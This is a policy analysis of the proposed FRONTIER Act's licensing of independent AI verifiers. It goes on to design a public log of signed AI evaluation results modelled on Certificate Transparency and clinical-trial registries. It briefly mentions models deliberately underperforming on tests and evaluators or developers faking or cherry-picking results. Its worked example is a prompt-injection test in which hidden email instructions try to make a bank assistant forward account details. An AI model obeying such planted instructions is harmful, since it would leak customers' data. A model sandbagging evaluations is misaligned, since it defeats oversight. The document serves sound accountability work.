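This standard leaves a lot of room for judgement. Suppose a model is expected to bring $20 billion in benefits, and an IVO thinks it has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so on the simplest reading the model passes. An equally competent IVO that put the chance at 3% would fail it. Nobody has a settled method for choosing between 1% and 3%, which will make it hard to prove that an IVO's conclusion was careless.

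### What the IVO sees and who gets its report

A very large developer would have to give its IVO timely access to unredacted documents, staff, systems and anything else reasonably necessary. The developer could impose only narrow security and confidentiality rules, and the IVO would have to describe any serious limits in its report. METR had to negotiate for access like this at Anthropic. However, the bill would not stop a developer from replacing an IVO whose findings it dislikes.

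The IVO must report at least every six months. The process is as follows:

1. The IVO sends its report at the same time to the developer and to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official.
2. The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO what it will do about any faults.
3. The IVO has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends its response and the IVO's opinion to the Under Secretary. By the same deadline it publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

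Because the developer and the government receive the report at the same time, it is harder for the developer to have a bad finding softened before the government sees it. But the bill does not expressly forbid an IVO from discussing a draft with its client.

If an IVO later decides that a favourable finding no longer holds, it has seven days to send a supplemental report. But the developer has to publish only the regular reports, not the supplemental report or the IVO's opinion on the developer's fixes. For up to six months, the public could be reading a favourable assessment that the IVO had already withdrawn.

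Developers may redact trade secrets, security details, methods of preventing risks and anything that would endanger the public if published, but they must describe and justify each redaction. Federal and participating state officials can ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction they think goes too far, but researchers and journalists cannot. Anthropic could probably have made many of the same redactions to METR's report under these rules, but a government official would have had the full version.

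### Repeat assessments

The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings, check that a developer has made the recommended fixes, or follow up on a major change in risk. A different IVO could do the work, and the developer would have to give it access.

This is the bill's closest equivalent to the repeat visits in Gujarat, which worked partly because every auditor knew a repeat visit could follow. The FRONTIER Act sets no minimum number of repeat assessments and does not require the Under Secretary to choose them at random. If six developers each received two reports a year, repeating 20% of them, as in Gujarat, would add two or three assessments a year, which seems manageable even for a small field.

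A second IVO also needs to know what the first one tested. Developers and IVOs must keep each full report and its supporting materials for five years. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight will still begin too late without truly independent verification and records made as events happen. The early drafts in the Delve case show why dates matter, but the bill does not specifically require an IVO to keep its drafts or record when it ran each test.

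### When an IVO must lose its licence

To get a licence, an IVO must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its methods, staff and subcontractors. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence after finding any of the following:

- The IVO's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate.
- The IVO has departed from its plan in a way that seriously impairs its work.
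- A change has compromised its independence from the AI industry.
- A model it verified has failed to meet the standard for reducing catastrophic risk.
- New technology has made its methods obsolete.
- It has broken its other duties under the bill's section on IVOs.

An IVO has a defence if a model it verified fails. To use it, the IVO must show that it identified the fault in a report and recommended adequate fixes, and that the failure happened because the developer did not make them. This gives IVOs a strong reason to report faults in writing. It might also encourage them to list every conceivable weakness so that they can point to a warning later. The requirement for adequate fixes limits this tactic, but a developer that receives 200 recommendations may struggle to tell which ones matter.

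The Under Secretary could in principle treat a model's weak safeguards as a failure and revoke the licence, even if nobody had been hurt. But a disaster would not prove that the IVO was wrong, since a model that meets the standard can still have some chance of causing one. The bill defines an assessment as a review of the developer's framework and practices, but this ground for revocation refers to "models verified by the IVO". If a developer releases several models between reports, it is unclear which of them its IVO has verified.

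The list is stricter than the browser makers' root programs, which can choose between several milder sanctions. The regulations could require corrective action for lesser problems, but the Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence after making any of the listed findings. An IVO could therefore have to close after one honest mistake about one model, although an Under Secretary who thinks that too harsh can avoid making the finding.

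Much therefore depends on an office that the bill barely describes. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out that a single line in the definitions establishes it. The Secretary of Commerce appoints the Under Secretary, who has 180 days to write the licensing rules. Expert panels would advise on licences, but the bill gives the Under Secretary no fixed term, no protection from dismissal and no dedicated money for overseeing IVOs. Such an official might hesitate to revoke a licence that a large developer wanted to keep, or revoke one for political reasons.

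### After a revocation

The FRONTIER Act has no clause on what happens to an IVO's earlier assessments when it loses its licence. The old reports could stay on developers' websites without a warning, and only licensed IVOs have a duty to correct outdated findings. The Under Secretary could order new assessments from another IVO but would not have to. The bill requires a public list of large developers but not of licensed IVOs.

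It is also unclear what a developer must do when its IVO loses its licence. Developers must retain a licensed IVO or face penalties of up to $1 million a day. The bill gives them 90 days to comply when they first grow large enough to need an IVO, but no grace period when their IVO's licence is revoked. The EU's AI Act at least has rules for transferring certificates to another notified body. The Under Secretary could write similar rules for IVOs, and would be wise to do so before the first revocation.

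Revoking an IVO's licence would be less disruptive in one respect than removing a certificate authority (CA). The bill does not make a favourable assessment a condition of releasing a model, so an IVO's failure would not cut off customers' access to the models it assessed. Only the Secretary of Commerce could suspend access, through a separate emergency order based on an imminent catastrophic risk. An IVO that sees such a risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours.

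The harder problem is finding a replacement. If n IVOs share the work equally, revoking one licence increases the workload of each remaining IVO by 1/(n − 1):

| Licensed IVOs before the revocation | Extra work for each remaining IVO |
|---|---|
| 5 | 25% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 2 | 100% |
| 1 | No IVO left |

The last row could occur, because the duty to hire an IVO begins no more than a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one with room for a client. Few people have the skills for this work, and the independence rules will exclude some firms that employ them. Staff from a failed IVO could move to another, but they would need to learn a new client's systems. If there were only two or three IVOs, the Under Secretary would have much the same problem as Google had with Symantec, but Google had dozens of Symantec's competitors ready to take its customers.

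The bill acknowledges the danger by requiring the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs, to report to Congress every year. GAO would count the licensed IVOs, judge whether they could meet demand and look for threats to their independence, but it would not check individual assessments.

### Secrecy and immunity from lawsuits

The FRONTIER Act would exempt from the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) all the assessment reports and supporting material that the Under Secretary receives. FOIA already protects trade secrets, but an agency normally has to release the parts of a document that it has no legal reason to withhold, and a court can review its decision. Developers and IVOs may write more frankly if competitors cannot request their documents. But the public would depend on the developer's redacted copy, and on an Under Secretary who might be embarrassed by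 evidence of a lax IVO. Congress could still demand the documents for itself.

The bill would give IVOs unusually broad immunity from lawsuits. Nobody could sue an IVO over losses from a catastrophic risk in a model it had assessed, as long as it had a licence at the time, even if it later lost that licence. The only exception is for deaths and serious physical injuries caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove with "clear and convincing evidence". The bill borrows its definition of wilful misconduct from a law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. Victims could not demand the IVO's internal documents until the IVO had had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case.

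Suppose an IVO deliberately hid a fault in a model, and the model then carried out a cyberattack that cost a hospital $2 billion but injured nobody. The hospital could not sue the IVO. The bill forbids IVOs from knowingly misleading the government, but its fines for breaking the rules on assessments apply only to developers. A dishonest IVO could lose its licence and might be prosecuted under the general law against lying to the government.

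There is a good argument for some protection, since a single catastrophe could cost far more than any evaluator owns, and competent firms might refuse the work if they had to bear the loss. A jury that has seen the disaster may also blame an IVO for missing something that was not obvious beforehand. But these points support a limit on damages more than they support immunity for deliberate fraud that causes only financial loss. Lawsuits also uncover evidence. The French cases over PIP implants were slow, but they established what TÜV Rheinland's auditors had failed to check. The FRONTIER Act would block most such cases and exempt the files from information requests.

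Insiders might still expose a lax IVO, as they allegedly exposed Delve. The June draft of the bill protected employees who report wrongdoing, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but the July bill does not. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticises the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. The bill would let members of the public report serious safety incidents confidentially, but an IVO could skip its tests without causing an incident.

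### Connecticut, California and other states

Connecticut's SB 5, a broad AI law enacted in spring 2026, sets up a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs. According to the Institute for Law & AI, certification by an IVO would help a company defend itself in court but would not fully protect it from liability.

If a certificate is only one factor in the company's favour, someone who has been harmed can still sue and argue that the IVO did poor work. This gives the company a reason to choose an IVO whose methods will withstand hostile questioning. A company that expects few lawsuits has less reason to be this careful and may prefer a cheap certificate.

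The limit of five makes the IVOs easier to supervise, but it also means withdrawing one approval could remove a fifth of the market. The state cannot learn much from only five IVOs about which kinds are reliable. It would learn more by having a second IVO repeat some assessments and comparing the results, as in Gujarat.

California's SB 813, which Fathom backed, went further than Connecticut's law. It would have shielded developers from lawsuits over harm if they met the standards of a private organisation accredited by the state's attorney general. The bill failed in the 2026 session. Under SB 813, a lenient certifier would have been especially valuable to a careless developer, and the people with the most reason to expose that certifier would have lost their right to sue. Supporters could answer that few developers would volunteer for strict standards without a substantial reward. Connecticut's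 pilot will give some evidence on this, because it offers a smaller reward.

Virginia has told a state commission to study IVOs. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the state laws on advanced AI that the FRONTIER Act would displace. The bill would stop states from placing new obligations on developers concerning transparency, outside audits and incident reports for catastrophic risks. Connecticut's pilot might survive if certification remains voluntary, since it would then impose no obligation.

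The timing could leave a gap. The ban on state rules has no delayed start, while the licensing rules could take 180 days and developers could then have a year after the first licence to hire an IVO. That is about 18 months even if the Under Secretary issues a licence on the day the rules are ready. AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, wants state laws to remain in force until their federal replacements are ready. The June draft would have limited the states for three years. The July bill would limit them on fewer subjects, but with no end date.

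### What each side would do about a lax evaluator

Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, wants verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*. Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, are the bill's main sponsors. On this view, the government can judge IVOs by whether the models they assess turn out to be safe, without having to understand every test. It removes the IVOs that fail and lets competitors take their clients. This would work well for frequent, visible failures, but catastrophes are rare. If an IVO overlooks a 1% yearly chance of disaster, there is still about a 90% chance (0.99^10) that nothing happens for ten years and the IVO's record looks excellent. The accountability Freedman wants would therefore have to come mainly from repeat assessments, which the bill permits but does not guarantee.

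CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports "parts of" the bill, including the outside audits. The company had not backed a federal requirement of this kind before. A careful developer has a sound reason to want one, since strict evaluations cost money and a compulsory system would stop rivals from saving money by skipping them. The developer would also want the government to remove lax IVOs that its rivals used. But it would choose its own IVO, and it would have much less reason to complain if that one were lax.

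Developers that oppose the bill could reasonably object that an outside firm with access to everything is an attractive target for spies, and that the standard is too vague for anyone to know in advance whether they meet it. The vagueness also lets an IVO that is worried about its licence demand expensive changes. These objections support strict security rules and clearer tests, but they do little to address lax evaluators, because a developer that relied on voluntary evaluations could still pick a lenient one.

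The Institute for Law & AI's essay argues that the main flaw in IVO schemes is that developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them. It proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead. An insurer that relied on a lax evaluator would undercharge for dangerous models and lose money on claims, so it would have a reason to find a better evaluator without waiting for an official to prove anything. Charlie Bullock, who works at the same institute, nevertheless called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he said it still had flaws.

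Insurance improves incentives most where claims are frequent enough for insurers to learn from them. For catastrophes, an insurer could collect premiums for years before discovering that its evaluator was useless. It also cares only about losses up to the policy limit. With a $1 billion limit, it would pay 2% of the cost of a $50 billion disaster. Developers would also choose their own insurers, and might favour one that asked few questions. High minimum coverage and a regulator that checks insurers' methods could reduce these weaknesses, but this would require much of the government expertise that private oversight was meant to replace.

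The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, has proposed a clearinghouse. Its effect on lax evaluators would depend on its powers. If it collected the developers' fees and assigned the evaluators, it could break the link between payment and leniency, as the Gujarat experiment did. But it would then decide which evaluators got work, so developers would try to influence it instead of the evaluators. If it only gathered reports, it could check them for copied text or inconsistent results, but with perhaps a dozen reports a year on the largest developers, it would have little to compare.

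Congress could have evaluators assigned without creating a new institution. It could amend the FRONTIER Act so that the Under Secretary chooses each developer's IVO from the licensed ones and pays it from a fee on developers. Developers would no longer have a say in who assesses them, though IVOs would still need their cooperation. This would remove much of the competition that Fathom values, but IVOs could still compete for assignments based on the results of their repeat assessments.

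### The bill in December 2026

Obernolte, Trahan and four other members introduced the bill on July 23, and the House sent it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). One of the sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, pushed for a committee to consider amendments in September and wanted to add rules on containing AI models, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026). Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

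On November 19 Trahan released a summary of an updated version of the July bill and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. The update may close some of the bill's gaps. The same day, three other members outlined a competing proposal (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. If it has not passed the FRONTIER Act by then, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

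## A public log of AI evaluations, how it would work and what it would miss

Under the FRONTIER Act, each of the largest developers would publish its own evaluation reports, and readers would have to find and compare them. A public log modelled on Certificate Transparency (CT), the system of public logs for web certificates, could collect evaluators' findings in one place where neither the evaluator nor the developer could change them unnoticed. Each entry would be an attestation, a signed statement that a named evaluator ran a named test on a named system with a stated result. Nobody seems to run such a log for AI evaluations yet, but engineers have built most of the parts.

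### One entry, from filing to inspection

Suppose a developer called Birch wants to sell its model, Birch 3, to banks as an assistant that reads customers' emails. The banks worry that a fraudster could hide instructions in an email, such as a request to forward account details, and that the model would obey them. Birch hires an evaluator called Alder, which gives the model 500 emails with hidden instructions and counts how often it ignores them.

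| Field | Content | Filed |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator and purpose | Alder, on whether Birch 3 can safely read customers' email | Before the test |
| Model | Hash of the weights (the numbers the model learned in training), plus its instructions and settings | Before |
| Test | Hidden Instructions Test, version 2.1, with a hash of the 500 emails | Before |
| Access | Alder can query the model but not inspect its weights | Before |
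| Funding | Birch pays a flat fee of $60,000 | Before |
| Commitment | Hash of Alder's sealed plan, and a deadline for the result | Before |
| Result | 400 of 500 (80%), with a 95% confidence interval of 76% to 83% | After |
| Limits | English only, one attempt per email | After |
| Signatures | Alder signs both parts, and Birch signs the model's hash | Both |

The hashes are fingerprints of the model and the emails. Most of the fields come from ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government guide. Under the guide, evaluators should state their purpose, methods, the model's version and settings, the limits of the test and any conflicts of interest. They should also report confidence intervals, because a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right could plausibly score from 74% to 89% on similar questions.

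In its plan, Alder specifies how it will score the answers, how many times it will run the test, and a pass mark of 75%. To seal the plan, Alder adds a long random number and publishes only the hash of the two together. Without the random number, anyone could work out a short plan by hashing guesses until one matched. For example, a pass mark in whole percentages has only 101 possible values.

The entry then goes through these steps:

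1. Alder sends the first part to two logs with different operators.
2. Each log checks Alder's signature, adds the entry and returns a signed receipt, much like the signed certificate timestamp (SCT) that a certificate authority (CA) gets.
3. Birch checks the receipts and gives Alder access to the model.
4. Alder runs the test and files the second part, along with the plan and the random number.
5. Anyone can hash the plan and the random number and check that the result matches the commitment.
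6. If Alder misses its deadline, the log lists the entry as overdue.

Step 3 matters because the log can prove when Alder filed its plan but not when it began testing. With access before filing, Alder could run the test, see the score and then file a plan with a pass mark just below it. Birch also wants a pass, so it might cooperate. As a further safeguard, Alder could use a number that the logs publish after the filing to draw its 500 emails from a much larger collection, so it could not know in advance which emails would count.

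Monitoring this log would take few resources, since even 10,000 entries a year is tiny compared with the 15 million records a day that CT logs were receiving by 2022. Rival evaluators, researchers and journalists could each download the whole log and look for overdue entries, for small firms that report an implausible number of tests, and for text that recurs under different evaluators' names, as it allegedly did in the audit reports of Delve's customers. Birch would watch for entries about its models that it did not recognise.

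The banks would have to refuse unlogged claims themselves. They could adopt a purchasing rule to ignore any safety result without a valid receipt. Insurers, regulators and scientific journals could adopt the same rule.

### Sigstore and SCITT

Software publishers already log signed statements in a similar way. With Sigstore, a publisher logs in with an existing account, receives a short-lived certificate and signs its software. Sigstore then records the signature in a public log called Rekor, as *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) explains. A small evaluator using such a system would not have to guard a signing key for years, but anyone who took over its account could sign in its name. Rekor's records show who signed a piece of software but not which website distributed it.

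Another software project, in-toto, provides a format for the statements. According to *Agentic process evidence* (2026), each statement names one or more subjects and gives the type of claim and the claim itself. For Alder's entry, the subject would be the hash of Birch 3 and the type would be something like "AI evaluation result". *The AGNTCY Agent Directory Service* (2025) describes a directory of AI agents in which a publisher, an auditor and an evaluator can each sign the same record. Birch could therefore vouch only for the model's hash, and Alder only for the result.

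The most general design is SCITT, a standard that the Internet Engineering Task Force published in June 2026. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud et al., 2026) describes it as a generalisation of CT to statements about any product. An issuer signs a statement and sends it to a log operator, which checks it against a published policy and returns a receipt. The operator must add the statement to the log before releasing the receipt, which avoids the day-long delay in older CT logs. An issuer with sensitive material can register only a hash, as Alder does with its plan.

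Under SCITT, an issuer that learns something new about a product should register a second statement under the same subject, where readers of the first can find it. The FRONTIER Act would let a developer wait until the next regular report to publish an evaluator's correction.

However, SCITT operators do not need to understand what they are logging. *Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable* (2026) notes that the standard leaves the meaning of statements to "profiles", extra rules for a particular use. Somebody would have to write one for AI evaluation and decide, for example, whether a log may accept an entry with a blank funding field. Testing software would also need to sign its reports. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) proposes a common format for testing AI agents, but its current release produces unsigned reports that anyone who handles them could edit. Signatures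 and hashes are planned but not yet available.

### Tests inside protected hardware

Alder never sees Birch 3's weights, so it has to take Birch's word for the hash. Birch could let Alder test a safer model than the one it sells. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose running the test in an enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory and keeps out even the machine's owner. Their method works like this:

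1. The enclave starts from published software and creates an encryption key. The hardware signs a report of exactly which software is running.
2. The developer and the evaluator each check that report. The developer then sends the encrypted model, and the evaluator sends the encrypted test.
3. The enclave runs the test and releases only the overall result, so neither side learns the other's secrets.
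4. The hardware signs a statement that ties the result to hashes of the model, the test software and the questions. The statement goes into a public log.

A customer can later use the model inside another enclave, which compares the model's hash with the logged one and signs each answer. A bank could then confirm that it was using the model Alder had tested. This is the closest of the proposals to a browser's check for SCTs.

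The prototype ran on Amazon's cloud with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that anyone can download. Schnabl and colleagues gave it 500 prompts from each of three standard tests and measured the cost per 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that a model processes:

| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor, with enclave | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| Ordinary processor, no enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 |
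| GPU (the usual chip for AI), no enclave | $0.12 | 202 |

The prototype's measured cost was about 48 times that of a GPU. Most of the increase came from using an ordinary processor, because the prototype's enclaves could not use a GPU. The enclave then roughly doubled the cost. Schnabl and colleagues report the system's cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that figure matches the cost of the processor without the enclave.

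Time would be a bigger problem than money. If this small model wrote 500 tokens about each of Alder's emails, the test would cost $14.50 in the enclave instead of $0.30, but would take about 38 hours instead of 21 minutes. Schnabl and colleagues also had to compress the model to fit it into memory. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test, while the uncompressed version scored 58.9% on the GPU, so a result from the enclave might not apply to the model customers get.

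They expect enclaves that work with GPUs to reduce the overhead to as little as fivefold. In 2025, however, these enclaves could not split one model across several GPUs, which the largest models require.

Everyone must also trust the hardware maker, which was Amazon for the prototype. Researchers have found several weaknesses in enclaves of this kind. The parties could repeat the test on hardware from different makers and let readers decide which results to believe, but a single compromised enclave could then leak the model or the questions. The method also works only for tests that a computer can run and score, so it could not have replaced METR's interviews at Anthropic. It does not show whether the questions were good or whether the model deliberately underperformed.

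### Records of single decisions

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) applies the same hardware to a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant applications. The agency wants to keep its scoring rules secret so that applicants cannot tailor their proposals to the model. But a rejected applicant may suspect that the agency switched models or changed the rules. AI evaluators face the same conflict between keeping a test secret and letting others check how they used it.

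Under Bicakci's design, the agency first publishes a signed list of hashes for the approved model, scoring rules, instructions and software. A public log holds the list, so the agency cannot revise it after a complaint. The model then scores each application in an enclave, which signs a record linking the application, the approved set-up and the scores. An appeal board can check this record without seeing the rules. Bicakci would prefer an independent keeper for the list, because an agency in charge of its own list has a conflict of interest. The paper does not measure cost. Bicakci claims only that the record shows the approved model scored the application, not that the score was fair.

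*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) examines records that could be lost in a crash. Beshane's software checks requests to an AI system against a policy and issues a signed receipt for each decision. On one computer, it handled 27,193 requests a second when it left the records in temporary memory, but only about 242 when it saved each record to disk before replying. Saving to disk also raised the typical delay from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds.

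That would slow a busy online service, but an evaluator would barely notice it. Saving receipts for Alder's 500 emails would take about two seconds, and the receipts would make it harder, but not impossible, for Alder to drop the 50 worst answers and try again. Beshane acknowledges that whoever holds the signing key can leave out records before sealing a batch, or keep two versions of the history, unless outsiders compare what they have seen. A receipt also does not prove that the model ran at all.

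### False entries and repeat tests

If Alder never ran the test and made up the 80%, the log would still accept the entry. The SCITT standard warns that registering a statement "only proves it was produced by an Issuer". *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of how the two fields overlap, makes the related objection to recording hashes of models that knowing exactly which model you have does not tell you whether to trust it.

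Random repeat tests would help, as they did with polluting plants in Gujarat. Suppose 20 entries in the log are false, and a second evaluator repeats 5% of all entries, chosen at random. Each false entry has a 95% chance of escaping, so the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

At Gujarat's rate of 20%, it would be about 99%. But at the lower rate, an evaluator that files just one false entry has a 95% chance of going undetected. Repeat tests therefore deter habitual cheats better than occasional ones, unless the penalty is severe.

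This calculation assumes that a repeat test always exposes a false entry, but honest results also differ by chance. Suppose Birch 3 really ignores 80% of hidden instructions, and two honest evaluators each test it on 500 emails of the same kind:

1. The standard error of one score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points.
2. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is √2 times as large, or about 2.5 points.
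3. In 95% of such pairs, the scores will differ by no more than 1.96 × 2.5, or about 5 points.

If Alder added three points to its score, one repeat test could not show it. Using the same 500 emails both times would reduce the variation to the randomness in the model's own answers. With fresh emails, each evaluator would need about 12,300 to bring the margin to one point. If repeat tests expose only half of the false entries they cover, the 64% above falls to 40%.

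Small exaggerations are easier to detect across many entries. Suppose 20 repeat tests of Alder's work show that its scores were three points too high on average. Chance would be a poor explanation, because the margin of error for an average of 20 differences is only about 1.1 points. This comparison requires a record of all of Alder's results, which the log would provide.

The second evaluator would need the same version of the model, so developers would have to keep old versions and give evaluators access to them. The FRONTIER Act would let a federal official order only the very largest developers to give such access.

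### Missing entries and filing in advance

A developer could also keep bad results out of the log. If Birch hired five evaluators and publicised only the most favourable result, every entry in the log could be true and readers would still be misled. CT mostly avoids this problem because an attacker can't use a false certificate until a browser accepts it, whereas an unfavourable evaluation does Birch no harm if nobody sees it.

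If evaluators must register each test before running it, there is a record of the test before anyone knows the result. Medicine has tried this with clinical trials. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of heart treatments funded by the US government. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main measure, and none had been registered before publication. All 25 trials published from 2000 onwards were registered, and only two (8%) found such a benefit. Twelve of those 25 found a benefit on some other heart-related measure, so researchers could have reported many more successes if they had not declared a main measure.

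The comparison cannot prove that registration caused the drop. Other things changed around 2000, and there may have been fewer effective heart drugs left to find. Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as registered as long as its entry came before publication. Eighteen of the 25 trials had received their first funding before the American registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, so many were probably well under way when they registered. In psychology, *Preregistration in practice* found that studies filed in advance reported positive results as often as other studies, though they used larger samples.

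AI researchers have started to recommend filing plans in advance, but *Reproducibility* (2025) reported that AI journals and conferences did not require it. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) cites Prep-Eval, a protocol written for AI evaluations. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological dangers, asks developers which results would have changed their conclusion. They get full credit only if they also say whether they filed this interpretation beforehand, in public or with a credible third party. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proposes that evaluators file the types of harm, the sampling method and the decision criteria. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends that reviewers ask how many configurations the researchers tried. Readers of LMArena's leaderboard needed the same information about Meta's 27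 variants.

Alder could file ten sealed plans with ten different pass marks, then open only the one that suited the result. To prevent this, the log would have to show how many plans Alder had filed for each model, and its rules would have to require Alder to open every one by the deadline.

Birch could still test the model privately and hire Alder only once it expected a pass, and a log can't record tests that nobody discloses. But buyers could ask Birch for a signed list of every outside evaluator that had tested the model. If the list were false, a whistleblower or regulator would have a specific claim to disprove.

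### Who would complain about a false entry

Birch would complain only about entries that made its model look worse, whereas a domain owner has a strong reason to report a false certificate. The false score would harm the banks, but they could not tell that it was false.

Birch's competitors are closest to the domain owner's position, because they lose sales when Birch exaggerates. They can also buy access to the released model and test it themselves. But they have their own reasons to find fault, and they may prefer not to challenge a lenient evaluator that they also use. Paying someone to check the log would be safer, and the money could come from the same pooled fund that could pay the evaluators. A paid monitor still would not know whether an entry was true the way a bank knows its own certificates. It could only look for warning signs and order a repeat test.

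### Secret tests and changing models

If Alder published its 500 emails, Birch could train its next model on them. With only a hash in the log, outsiders can confirm later that Alder did not swap the emails, but they cannot judge whether the emails were a fair test. Alder could publish them when it retires the test, perhaps after a year. By then Birch may have replaced the model, so publishing them would mainly help people decide whether to believe Alder's next evaluation.

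In the meantime, a public body could inspect the emails in confidence and add its signature to the entry. ISED suggests that impartial organisations, including government AI institutes, should keep secret test sets. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* proposes a technical version in which the developer cannot read the expected answers but the testing software can verify them.

Even a trivial update to the weights produces a new hash, so Alder's entry would not cover Birch 3.1, however similar it was to the earlier version. But Birch could change the model's instructions, filters or connected tools without touching the weights. These can affect a fraudster's chances just as much, so the entry has to include them. Otherwise customers might get a different version from the one that earned the score, as happened with o3 and Llama 4 Maverick.

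Entries could expire, as web certificates do, either after six months or as soon as Birch changes anything the entry covers. Birch would also publish a signed hash of the version it was selling, which a bank's software could compare with the log. Without enclaves, the bank would have to trust Birch to report the hash honestly. But Birch would have signed any false hash, so it would find it hard to blame a misunderstanding. Somebody would have to decide which updates are too small to need a new test, because developers would otherwise have a reason to delay security fixes.

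### Clinical trial registries, with and without a gatekeeper

Chrome automatically rejects an unlogged certificate, but no software stops a company from using an AI model with no logged evaluation. Filing would depend on people and institutions, as it does with clinical trial registries.

Leading medical journals were the first to put real pressure on researchers to register trials. Under a 2005 rule, they would consider publishing a new trial only if it had been registered before the first patient enrolled, according to the National Library of Medicine. *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* (Zarin, Tse and Ide, 2005) found that the number of registered trials rose by 73% in those five months, from 13,153 to 22,714. It had passed 40,000 by April 2007, according to *Update on Trials Registration* by the ICMJE, the group of journal editors that made the rule.

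But the rule bound only 12 journals, although many others adopted it. *Registration of published randomized trials* estimated that the registered share of published trials rose from 25% in 2005 to just 52% in 2015. Researchers who did not register could often publish elsewhere. Birch could likewise go elsewhere if only a few banks demanded log entries.

Results proved harder to get than registrations. A 2007 US law required sponsors of many trials to report results to ClinicalTrials.gov, with fines of up to $10,000 a day. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported results for 41% of them within the one-year deadline and for 64% overall. The rate was not improving, which the researchers attributed to a lack of enforcement.

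The figures are only somewhat better now. The American drug regulator found no results for 29.6% of the trials that very probably had to report them (FDA, 2026). On March 30 it reminded more than 2,200 companies and researchers to comply voluntarily. Outside pressure has not achieved much either. UAEM's *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* reports that the campaign group contacted sponsors with poor records, and that compliance among the 39 it followed rose by an average of 2.17% between December 2025 and March 2026.

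Sponsors were much better at registering trials and reporting results when they needed the regulator's approval. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* (Zou, Becker and colleagues, 2018) examined the trials behind 37 new psychiatric and neurological drugs. Sponsors had registered and reported results for all 41 trials that came under the 2007 law. Of the 101 earlier trials, they had registered 64% and reported results for 10%. The regulator had reviewed these trials when deciding whether to approve the drugs, so a sponsor could hardly conceal one.

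The need for approval may not explain the whole difference. All of these trials had industry funding, and DeVito and colleagues found that companies and sponsors with many trials reported more reliably in general. The sample was also small and left out drugs that the regulator had rejected. Still, reporting seems to improve far more when a buyer or regulator can refuse a product than when the law requires reporting but nobody enforces it.

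A gatekeeper that requires entries in a registry also has to check them. When companies rushed to register trials in 2005, they left the main outcome blank in 24% of their new records. Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020), in *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, found at least one discrepancy between the registry and the published article for 74% of late-stage trials in leading journals.

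*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) tested whether journals would correct misreported trial outcomes. The team compared 67 trials in five leading journals with the plans that researchers had filed. The articles on 58 of the trials left out planned outcomes or added new ones without saying so. The team wrote to the journals about all 58, but the journals published only 23 of the letters, and two journals rejected every letter they received. All five had publicly endorsed the reporting standard that the articles broke.

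Each trial took the team between one and seven hours to check. At that rate, about four people working full-time could compare 1,000 AI evaluations a year with the plans filed for them. A bank's software could do the simplest checks in seconds, such as confirming that the hash matches the model on sale, the entry hasn't expired and the score reached the filed pass mark. A person would still have to read the limits Alder listed and notice that its test covered only English, when some of the bank's customers write in Spanish.
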